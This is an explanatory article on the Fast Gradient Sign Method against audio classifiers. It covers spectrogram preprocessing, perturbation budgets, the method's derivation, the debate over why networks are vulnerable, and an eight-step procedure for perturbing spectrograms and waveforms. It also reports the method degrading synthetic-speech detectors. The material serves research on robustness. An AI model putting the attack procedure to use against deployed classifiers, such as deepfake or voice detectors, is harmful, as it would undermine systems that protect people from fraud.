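# The Fast Gradient Sign Method against audio classifiers

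## Audio classifiers and adversarial examples

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a way to make a trained classifier give wrong answers. An attacker works out how the classifier's error depends on each number in its input, then shifts every number by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method and tested it on images. Researchers now use it against audio classifiers too. An audio classifier takes a recording and returns one label: the kind of sound in it (a car horn, a gunshot), the genre of a song, who is speaking, or whether a voice is real or synthetic.

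In most audio classifiers, software first converts the sound wave into a grid of numbers that resembles a greyscale image, and a network of the kind built for images then classifies the grid. This makes FGSM easy to apply to audio, but the attacker usually changes the grid, which nobody can listen to, and this causes many of the method's difficulties with audio.

### From waveform to label

A music classifier from *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019) is a good worked example because its dimensions are all documented. It sorts songs from GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 thirty-second clips, into ten genres with 100 clips each.

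A digital recording is a list of samples, each one the height of the sound wave at one instant. Recordings in GTZAN have 22,050 samples per second. Koerich and colleagues cut every track into five-second segments that overlap by 75%, which gives 21 segments per track and 5 × 22,050 = 110,250 samples per segment.

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) then slides a short window along the segment and measures how much of each frequency the window contains. Here the window is 512 samples long, about 23 milliseconds, and moves 256 samples at a time (the "hop"), so neighbouring windows share half their samples. According to the documentation of librosa, a Python library for audio analysis, a shorter window is better at separating two clicks in quick succession but worse at separating two close pitches.

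The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.stft*, a standard implementation, gives formulas for the size of the result. If the software pads the ends of the clip to centre each window on its time step, there are 1 + ⌊110,250 / 256⌋ = 431 windows. There are 512 / 2 + 1 = 257 frequencies, from 0 to 11,025 Hz in steps of about 43 Hz. The grid therefore has 431 × 257 = 110,767 cells, slightly more than the clip's 110,250 samples.

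Each cell holds a complex number, which splits into a magnitude (how strong that frequency is in that window) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle). The classifier keeps only the magnitudes, and different waveforms can produce the same magnitude spectrogram. For instance, flipping the sign of every sample in a clip leaves the magnitudes unchanged. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, call the spectrogram and the waveform "bijectively convertible", meaning that each determines the other. That is wrong for magnitudes alone, and Koerich and colleagues had already pointed out that recovering the waveform without distortion requires keeping the phase separately.

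The next step converts the spectrogram to the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly the way hearing spaces pitch, finely at the low end and coarsely at the high end. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the mel filter bank as a matrix that projects frequency bins onto mel bands. In the genre classifier that matrix is 257 × 64, and each of its 64 columns is a triangle of weights over a range of neighbouring frequencies. The output is a 431 × 64 mel spectrogram with 27,584 cells, about a quarter of the original count. Of the two common formulas for the mel scale, librosa defaults to Slaney's and PyTorch's audio package to HTK's, so the two libraries can turn the same clip into different arrays. An attacker who rebuilds a classifier's pipeline with the wrong formula will compute gradients for a slightly different input.

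Many classifiers also take a logarithm and rescale the result. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) attacked five networks that sort sounds into 41 classes. Three of the five use the same preprocessing, which resamples the audio to 32,000 Hz, uses a 1,024-sample window with a 512-sample hop, pools into 64 mel bands, takes the logarithm, and divides by the largest absolute value in the array. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so doubling a faint sound changes a cell's value as much as doubling a loud one. The division puts every value in the range from −1 to 1.

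The last stage is the genre classifier, a convolutional neural network that slides small filters over the grid to detect local patterns, as it would in a photograph. Its final layer has ten outputs, one per genre, which the softmax function turns into class probabilities, positive numbers that add up to 1. Each segment gets the label with the highest probability. A vote across a track's 21 segments then decides the track's label. On unattacked music, the network labels 75.29% of segments correctly, and 81.87% of tracks after the vote.

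Other designs change parts of this chain. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) put the same front end (STFT, mel, logarithm) before a convolutional network and, separately, before a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Koerich and colleagues also trained a second network that takes the 110,250 samples instead of a spectrogram. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) number the stages of the chain, from sound in the air through digital audio and features to the model's input and output, and point out that an attacker with access to a stage can insert a perturbation there.

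### The loss and its gradient

During training, the loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a jazz segment, the loss is 0.11 if the network gives jazz a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives jazz 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the input and y is the correct label.

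Training uses the gradient of the loss J with respect to the weights θ. This gradient has one slope per weight, and the training program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds θ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input x instead. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so any software that can train a network can also compute the attacker's gradient.

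For the genre classifier, the gradient with respect to the input is an array of 431 × 64 slopes, one for each cell of the mel spectrogram. A slope of 0.5 in some cell means that raising the cell by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. This is approximate because the slope describes the loss only near the current input. If the program also differentiates through the logarithm, the mel matrix and the STFT, it can compute the gradient with respect to the waveform, which has 110,250 slopes, one per sample. Bhattacharya and colleagues built their front end to allow this.

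### Adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to real data, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term evasion attack for altering a deployed model's inputs in this way, and does not require the wrong answer to have high confidence. The attacker replaces the input x with x + δ, where δ is the perturbation.

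Subramanian and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks from targeted ones. An untargeted attack on a jazz track succeeds if the classifier gives it any label other than jazz. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must return a particular label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as metal.

Neither definition specifies what counts as "small" or "similar". Ideally, no listener could hear the difference, but Travers and colleagues argue that nobody can verify this, because it would have to hold for every listener, volume, piece of equipment and background noise. Researchers therefore set a numerical limit on the perturbation, and there are two common ways to do this.

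### Measuring the perturbation

The max norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute value among its entries. An attacker limited to a max norm of ε may change every entry of the input by up to ε in either direction, so all 27,584 entries of a 431 × 64 spectrogram may change at once.

ε has the units of whatever array the attacker is changing, and a value of ε without its array means very little. Goodfellow and colleagues tied theirs to the precision of the data: a digital image often stores 8 bits per pixel, and their ε of 0.007 for one large image network matches the smallest step that such a file can record. A log-mel spectrogram has no comparable built-in step. *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022) uses ε = 0.1 directly on log-mel values. If such an array holds natural logarithms of energy with no further scaling, 0.1 means a change of about 10% in a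 band's energy. If it holds decibels, the same 0.1 means about 2%. And on a spectrogram saved as an 8-bit picture, with values from 0 to 255 as in one of the setups that Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe, it is a tenth of one grey level and rounding would wipe it out.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the whole perturbation with the whole clip. Koerich and colleagues compute it in decibels as

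$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}{\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)}$$

where x and δ are now waveforms and RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared sample. Take a clip with an RMS of 0.1. A perturbation with an RMS of 0.01 gives 20 dB, and one with an RMS of 0.001 gives 40 dB. Higher is quieter.

Converting between ε and SNR requires knowing the clip's RMS. If a perturbation changes every sample of a waveform by exactly 0.01, its RMS is 0.01, which gives an SNR of 20 dB in the clip above. In a quieter clip, with an RMS of 0.02, the same ε gives only 6 dB, which is loud hiss. An SNR limit avoids this problem because the allowed perturbation scales with the clip's RMS. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat et al., 2026) uses a limit of 30 dB, which holds the perturbation's RMS to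 about 3.2% of the clip's.

SNR is a poor measure of audibility. It averages over the whole clip, so noise in a silent gap counts the same as noise under a drum hit, and Mousavi and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee anything about perception. Koerich and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the threshold of audibility at 20 dB. In their own test, which had only four listeners at a desktop computer, the listeners heard differences in all the pairs of original and attacked clips, mostly as a "small background noise".

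### Measuring the damage

Success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose label changes as the attacker intended. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Whether the two add up to 100% depends on which clips the researchers count. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of clips and an untargeted attack flips half of those. Robust accuracy is then 40%. The success rate is 50% if it covers only the clips that the classifier got right before the attack, and higher if it also covers the clips that were already wrong.

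Bhattacharya and colleagues explain that classifier accuracy and attack success measure different things when an attack is targeted. If a clip is misclassified but does not receive the attacker's chosen label, it lowers both the classifier's accuracy and the attack's success rate.

Robust accuracy depends on the attacks tried, and a better attack can only lower it. Mousavi and colleagues deal with this by running four attacks and counting a clip as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. On spoken keyword recognition, one of their hardened speech models has an accuracy of 68.4% to 79.5% under the individual attacks, but 67.4% when it must classify a clip correctly under all four. The last figure is lower because different attacks cause errors on different clips.

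Accuracy under attack means little without clean accuracy, the score on unattacked inputs, and chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. Bhattacharya and colleagues report 48.50% under FGSM for a classifier of city noises, which is a serious loss only because the same classifier scores 86.22% on clean clips. When Koerich and colleagues attacked their genre classifier with an iterative relative of FGSM, its accuracy fell from 81.87% to 12.09%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common genres. The hardened emotion recognition model of Mousavi and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 64.0% and a robust accuracy of 29.6%, which is only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four equally likely emotions. Over the 41 sound classes of Subramanian and colleagues, the same 29.6% would be about twelve times chance.

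An attacker who knows the right answer can also make a classifier do worse than chance by pushing it away from that answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) gives an example with detectors of synthetic speech. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random pair of one real and one fake clip in the right order. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. Under FGSM, AUC dropped to 0.35, which means the detectors ranked most pairs in the wrong order, and the equal error rate rose to 0.62.

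Success rates also need a baseline, because ordinary noise causes mistakes too. Subramanian and colleagues added white noise to their clips at an SNR of 20 dB, and 21.14% of the labels changed. An attack at that SNR has to change clearly more than 21% of labels to show that using the gradient helps.

### What the attacker has to know

NIST defines a white-box attack as one that assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Esmaeilpour et al. and Koerich et al. both include the training data in that knowledge, but computing the gradient requires only the architecture, the weights, and the clip with its label, plus the preprocessing if the attacker wants to perturb the waveform.

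In a transfer attack, the attacker has no gradients from the target. They make the adversarial example on a different classifier whose weights they have, and hope the target makes the same mistake. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by taking examples made against each of their five networks and running them on the other four.

However much an attacker knows about the model, changing the 431 × 64 array directly requires access to the pipeline after software has converted the sound. In the black-box scenario of Esmaeilpour and colleagues, the attacker lacks that access and can only submit a waveform and read the label. The perturbation must then exist as sound and survive when the system computes a new spectrogram.

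## How the single-step attack works

### Deriving the step

An attacker with a budget of ε wants the perturbation δ that raises the loss as much as possible, while no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the usual symbol for the max norm. The loss of a deep network is too complicated for anyone to solve this exactly, so FGSM solves an easier problem. It treats the loss as if its slopes were the same everywhere as they are at the clean input. This is the first-order approximation:

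$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i$$

where n is the number of input values and g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th one.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum large. Each δ_i appears in just one term of the sum, and the max norm limits each δ_i separately. The attacker can therefore choose the entries one at a time, a property that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, call separability. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Anything smaller gives up some of the available increase. Putting all the entries together gives the FGSM formula:

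$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

Suppose an input has only three cells, with slopes of 0.5, −0.02 and 0.001, and ε is 0.01. FGSM changes the cells by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. The third change adds only 0.00001 to the loss, but it doesn't increase the max norm, which is the size of the largest change and is already 0.01 from the first cell.

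If the attacker must instead limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the best step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to the allowed length, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) note in *Prior Convictions*. The first cell above would then change 500 times as much as the third. If the slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the angle between the sign step and the gradient is about 37 degrees. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, treat this angle as a defect. Their corrected step beat sign-based attacks by 9.5% on average in untargeted attacks on networks whose gradients they did not use. This result does not contradict the derivation, which assumes that the attacker has the target's own gradient.

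*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), which uses FGSM in a method for making language models forget training data, gives a bound on the approximation's error. If moving the input by a distance r never changes the gradient by more than βr, the true maximum of the loss differs from the predicted one by at most (β/2)nε². Halving ε halves the predicted gain but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter, so the approximation is best at small budgets. The bound is loose for large inputs. With 27,584 cells and ε = 0.05, nε²/2 is already about 34, so the bound is useful only if β is tiny. Many networks also contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off, so no such β exists there.

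### Where the step is exact

For logistic regression, the approximation costs the attacker nothing. This classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability. With the two labels written as y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is

$$J = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = y\,(w \cdot x + b)$$

where m, the margin, is positive when the classifier is right. The loss falls whenever m rises, so the attacker who wants the highest loss needs the lowest m. But m is exactly linear in x. The argument about choosing ±ε one entry at a time therefore applies without any approximation, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the whole budget, however large ε is. It lowers m by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the loss becomes log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)). Goodfellow and colleagues print a version in which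 y also multiplies ε‖w‖₁, which is right only for y = 1.

Logistic regression also shows why it can help to ignore the size of the gradient. If the classifier is very confident, with m = 10, the slopes are only about 0.00005 times the weights. Their signs are unchanged, so FGSM still takes its full step.

### Choosing the wrong label

To push a clip toward a particular label t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct answer and then lowers it:

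$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

When a classifier has two classes, such as real and synthetic speech, the targeted step is the same as the untargeted one, because lowering the probability of one label raises the other's by the same amount. The two steps usually differ when there are ten genres, because the targeted step has to raise one genre's probability above those of the other nine.

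Goodfellow and colleagues tried a single gradient step toward a chosen class on images of random noise, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The step produced the chosen class every time for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes and 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes. Noise has no correct class for the step to overcome, so these rates do not carry over to real photographs or recordings. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that success may fall with more classes, because a step toward one class can raise another class's score even more.

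### Why small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier takes the genre network's spectrograms, which have 27,584 cells, and each of its weights is either 0.001 or −0.001. With ε = 0.05, FGSM moves each cell by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, so together they lower it by 27,584 × 0.00005 ≈ 1.38.

If the attacker instead picks each sign by flipping a coin, most of the contributions cancel. The average movement is zero, with a standard deviation of √27,584 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.008. FGSM produces a movement √27,584 ≈ 166 times that standard deviation, even though both perturbations change every cell by exactly 0.05.

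If this classifier is a logistic regression and a clip starts with a score of 0.7, the classifier gives the clip's label a probability of 67%. FGSM lowers the score to −0.68 and the probability to 34%, which flips the label. The random perturbation would typically change the probability by about 0.2 percentage points.

Goodfellow and colleagues write the general result as εmn, where m is now the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Adding inputs increases n without increasing the max norm, so in a classifier with enough inputs, individually negligible changes can add up to a large total change.

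### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM mostly on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They attacked logistic regression models, a shallow softmax classifier (logistic regression extended to ten classes), and maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Images | Classifier | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
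|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only 3s and 7s | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% on clean images) | – |
| MNIST | Shallow softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout networks were usually wrong, with very high confidence. Combining several networks barely helped. An ensemble of twelve still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble.

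These budgets are large. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.25 is a quarter of the full range, or about 64 grey levels in an 8-bit image. Every black pixel can become dark grey, and every white pixel can become light grey. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the attacked digits easily. That defence is reasonable for digits, but the perturbation is still visible. The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, so ε = 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

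The paper's famous panda example used a much smaller perturbation. With ε = 0.007, a single grey level, FGSM changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph of a panda. But the example covers only one photograph and doesn't give an error rate for that budget.

### The linear explanation

When researchers first found adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, they suggested that these inputs might be like the rational numbers among the reals, close to every ordinary input but almost impossible to hit by chance. Highly nonlinear networks could have adversarial inputs distributed this way.

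Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Designers choose ReLUs and maxout units because networks that behave almost linearly are easier to train. If a deep network is close to linear around its inputs, the εmn calculation applies to it too, and adversarial examples follow from having many inputs.

Besides the success of FGSM, Goodfellow and his colleagues had other evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. When they gradually increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the network's score for each class changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. They also attacked a radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear because it responds only to inputs near a stored point. It had an error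 of 55.4% on attacked MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. When the maxout network and the shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if the deep network resembles a linear one.

This evidence fits the explanation, but none of it measures how linear a network is between a clean input and its adversarial version. A single gradient step can also increase the loss when the network is nonlinear between those two points.

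### Measuring the linearity

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that follows a straight line through the input space and finds every point where the line enters a new region. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on lines from images to their FGSM versions.

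The FGSM line crossed many regions, so the network was not linear over the whole step. For normally trained networks on one of the two image collections, the line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The quartiles were 0.99 and 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed fewer regions than the random one.

The number of regions can overstate how nonlinear a network is, because neighbouring regions may have nearly identical slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur accept this, and concede that the linear explanation only needs the gradient to stay reasonably constant. So they also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients in all the regions along the line. The average difference was over 250%, which is much stronger evidence against the explanation than the number of regions. They also found that networks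 trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along the same distance. If excessive linearity caused the weakness, one would expect these more linear networks to be easier to fool.

Other measurements give more support to Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity claim. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) tested a weaker version, that image networks are linear only near images in which they recognise an object. Assuming this local linearity gave an error orders of magnitude smaller than assuming linearity everywhere. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of a CIFAR-10 network around randomly chosen images, in which the boundary between labels is roughly straight within the attack budget. However, a straight boundary doesn't rule out a changing gradient, because the loss can get steeper on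 the way to the boundary without the boundary bending.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step along the gradient can flip the sign of the output of most two-layer networks with random weights. Roughly, for an input of n values and length √n, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over any distance much shorter than √n. A step whose length doesn't grow with n therefore changes the output's sign before the gradient changes much. For n = 27,584 the input has a length of 166, so the step is a fraction of a percent to a few percent of the input's length, depending on the constants.

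The theorem covers ReLU networks with more units than inputs. These can have a huge number of regions and still behave almost linearly over the length of the step, which is another reason to discount the region counts. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to networks with more layers. Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis, but the theorems assume random weights, which training changes, and the 250% figure comes from trained networks. The theorems therefore confirm that near-linearity can cause adversarial examples, but not that it does so in networks people actually use.

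### Does having many inputs matter?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the εmn argument even for linear classifiers. Both the perturbation's effect on the score and the clean score itself grow with the number of inputs. If they grow at the same rate, the attacker gains nothing from the extra inputs.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They trained a linear classifier on each version, and both had an error of 2.7%. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the digits, they needed a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both perturbations have a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

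The objection holds for enlarged images, where each new pixel mostly repeats its neighbours. It is weaker where the clean contributions to the score partly cancel, because the clean score then grows more slowly with the number of inputs than the effect of a perturbation whose contributions all have the same sign. Spectrograms can be redundant in the same way as enlarged images. The genre network's windows already overlap by half, and halving the hop would double the number of cells without adding much new information about the sound. In the worked example, the clean score of 0.7 matters as much as the 27,584 cells, because a change of 1.38 would have had almost no effect on a clip with a score of 14.

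Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey to white, and then a person would change their answer too. Linearity and 10,000 input dimensions are therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

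One explanation starts from the fact that real data fills only a thin sheet of the input space. A boundary that separates two classes on the sheet can tilt to almost any angle without changing how the classifier labels real data. If it tilts far enough, it passes very close to the data, and a small step off the sheet crosses it. In one calculation, where the data's variance perpendicular to the sheet is a millionth of its variance along it, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. This explains how a classifier can score well on a test set and still be easy to attack, even if it is linear.

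Later work has not settled whether linearity causes the loss of accuracy. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. The results did not show that it does, but they connected the loss to the networks' high confidence in wrong labels. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists evidence on both sides.

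Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. They propose that the cause is interference between features, which occurs because networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to an earlier theory that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well on clean data but not on slightly perturbed data. Its experiments suggest that training against attacks makes networks drop such patterns, leaving fewer features to store.

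### What FGSM needs from the gradient

FGSM can work even if the linear explanation is wrong, because it uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured an average gradient change of 250%, but a gradient that becomes 3.5 times as long without changing direction has also changed by 250%, and all its signs are still correct. Their average does not distinguish this from a gradient that reverses direction. Ilyas and colleagues measured the change in direction separately, on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The gradients at successive steps of an iterative attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and they remained correlated over much longer steps.

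FGSM can work even when many of the signs are wrong. Ilyas and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05, but kept a random 20% of the correct signs and chose the other 80% by coin flip. About half of the coin flips were right by chance, so about 60% of the signs were correct in total, compared with 50% for pure noise. The network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

The worked example shows why this small advantage is enough. With 20% of the signs known, the score moves by about 0.2 × 1.38 = 0.28, which is still about 33 times the standard deviation of the score change from a random perturbation.

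Knowing 20% of the gradient's signs helps more if they belong to the inputs with the steepest slopes. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that using the correct signs for the steepest 30% of inputs produced a misclassification rate of around 70% on all three. They then built an attack that has no access to the gradient and guesses signs in large blocks, keeping a guess if the loss goes up. It needed an average of 12 queries to fool a standard MNIST network, far too few to work out the signs of 784 pixels individually.

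FGSM needs the signs of the slopes to give some indication of where the loss rises. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that FGSM suits ReLU networks but was much less effective at points far from the training data, where the gradients were vanishingly small. A slope keeps its sign however small it is, but a computer with limited precision can round a tiny slope to zero. The sign is then zero too, and FGSM leaves that input value unchanged.

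## Computing the perturbation on a spectrogram

An attacker can compute the FGSM step on the waveform, on the normalised log-mel array that the network takes as input, or on any array in between. The procedure is nearly the same in each case, but the choice greatly affects the meaning of ε and the resulting sound.

### The procedure

For one clip and its correct label, an untargeted attack goes as follows.

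1. Compute the features exactly as the target classifier does, with the same sampling rate, window, hop, mel formula, logarithm and normalisation.
2. Run the network on them with its weights fixed. Switch off anything that belongs only to training, such as dropout, which disables random units.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the correct label.
4. Backpropagate from the loss to the array that the attack will change. This gives one slope per entry.
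5. Replace each slope with its sign: +1, −1, or 0 if the slope is exactly zero.
6. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the array.
7. Clip every entry that has left the valid range back to the nearest allowed value.
8. Run the rest of the pipeline on the changed array and record the new label.

Clipping can make the change to a cell smaller than ε. If an array runs from −1 to 1 and a cell at 0.98 has a positive slope, ε = 0.05 raises it to 1.03 and clipping brings it back to 1, so the cell changes by only 0.02. The last step matters because the earlier steps don't guarantee a wrong label.

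The targeted version uses the chosen label in step 3 and a minus sign in step 6, and is easy to confuse with the untargeted version given here. *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) describes its FGSM as targeted but prints the untargeted formula.

Computing the perturbation is more complicated when the same moment of sound appears in the input more than once. The genre classifier of Koerich and colleagues cuts tracks into segments that overlap by 75%, so most moments lie in four segments. An attacker who computes the perturbation separately for each segment's spectrogram gets up to four different perturbations for the same moment, and no single track can contain all of them.

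Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, had a similar problem with clips as short as 0.3 seconds, because their software lengthens short spectrograms by repeating them. An attack on the lengthened array could change each copy differently. They changed the waveform instead, so backpropagation adds up the gradients from all the copies.

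### The normalised log-mel array

It is easiest to perturb the array that the network takes as input. Backpropagation then stops at the network's first layer, so the attacker can compute the features with any audio library, even one that cannot calculate gradients.

The size of the step in decibels then depends on the normalisation. Subramanian and colleagues' networks divide each clip's log-mel array by its largest absolute value, so ε = 0.05 means 4 dB in a clip where that value is 80 dB and 2 dB in one where it is 40 dB. Prinz and Flexer's pipeline rescales each of its 100 mel bands to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. After this rescaling, ε = 0.1 would mean 0.5 dB in a band with a standard deviation of 5 dB and 2 dB in a band with a standard deviation of 20 dB.

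In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on neural network whale classifiers*, Kurtin and Yu also standardised a decibel spectrogram before attacking it. They report that FGSM visibly alters the spectrogram above ε = 0.015. If ε is measured in standard deviations, and six standard deviations are displayed across 256 grey levels, then 0.015 is about two thirds of one level. That is too small to notice, so their ε probably refers to some other scale.

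An attack on the spectrogram can also produce inputs that no recording could. The pipeline in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) subtracts each band's short-time average. A perturbation added after the subtraction can raise one band for the whole clip, but if the same rise were in the recording, the subtraction would remove it.

### The spectrogram as a picture

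Some classifiers read the spectrogram as an image file. Esmaeilpour and colleagues, for example, use 8-bit images and require that a person looking at the image not notice the perturbation.

If a spectrogram image covers a range of 80 dB, from black at the quietest to white at the loudest, each grey level is 80/255 ≈ 0.31 dB. Image researchers often limit the perturbation to ε = 8/255 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. That is eight grey levels, or about 2.5 dB in this spectrogram.

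An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagating through it gives a gradient of zero. The attacker has to compute the gradient on unrounded values and round at the end, which removes any step smaller than half a level. Esmaeilpour and colleagues tried budgets from 0.001 upwards. Since 0.001 is less than half a level whether the scale ends at 1 or at 255, their smallest perturbations would be lost when saved to an 8-bit file.

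The perturbation is harder to interpret when the spectrogram is a colour image. A typical colour map gives each loudness one of 256 colours, but a pixel with separate red, green and blue values can take about 16.8 million. FGSM changes the three values independently, so most attacked pixels get a colour that doesn't correspond to any loudness. Replacing each of these colours with the nearest one in the map makes the spectrogram readable again, but may undo the attack.

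Resizing causes a related problem. Esmaeilpour and colleagues stretch or shrink every spectrogram to 128 × 128 pixels, and Kurtin and Yu enlarge theirs from 100 × 55 to 224 × 224. The enlarged array has about nine cells for every original one. An attacker who perturbs it can change neighbouring cells in opposite directions, although they would have nearly the same value in a real input. Shrinking the array back to its original size averages out much of these opposing changes.

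### The waveform

Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, attacked networks that recognise a speaker's gender, emotion or identity. They made an early case for changing the waveform directly, partly because rebuilding sound from features adds distortion. Rebuilding speech from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a heavily compressed summary of the spectrum, caused as much distortion before any attack as their own method did at ε = 0.101.

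Most features are not linear in the amplitude of the sound, so a small change in the features can require a large change in the waveform, and vice versa. Finding the smallest perturbation of a log-mel array is therefore a different problem from finding the quietest perturbation of the clip, even if the waveform can be rebuilt perfectly from the array.

Gong and Poellabauer's networks read 96,000 samples directly, six seconds at 16,000 per second, so the gradient didn't have to pass through an STFT or a logarithm. One network was recurrent: it read the clip in time order and kept a running memory. Its gradient was close to zero for about the first 60,000 samples, and rounding can easily destroy the signs of such small values. Gong and Poellabauer therefore computed the gradient on a convolutional network instead. At ε = 0.015, that network's error rate in telling angry speech from sad speech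 rose from 15% to 42.5%. They applied the step twice, so this is really a very short BIM attack.
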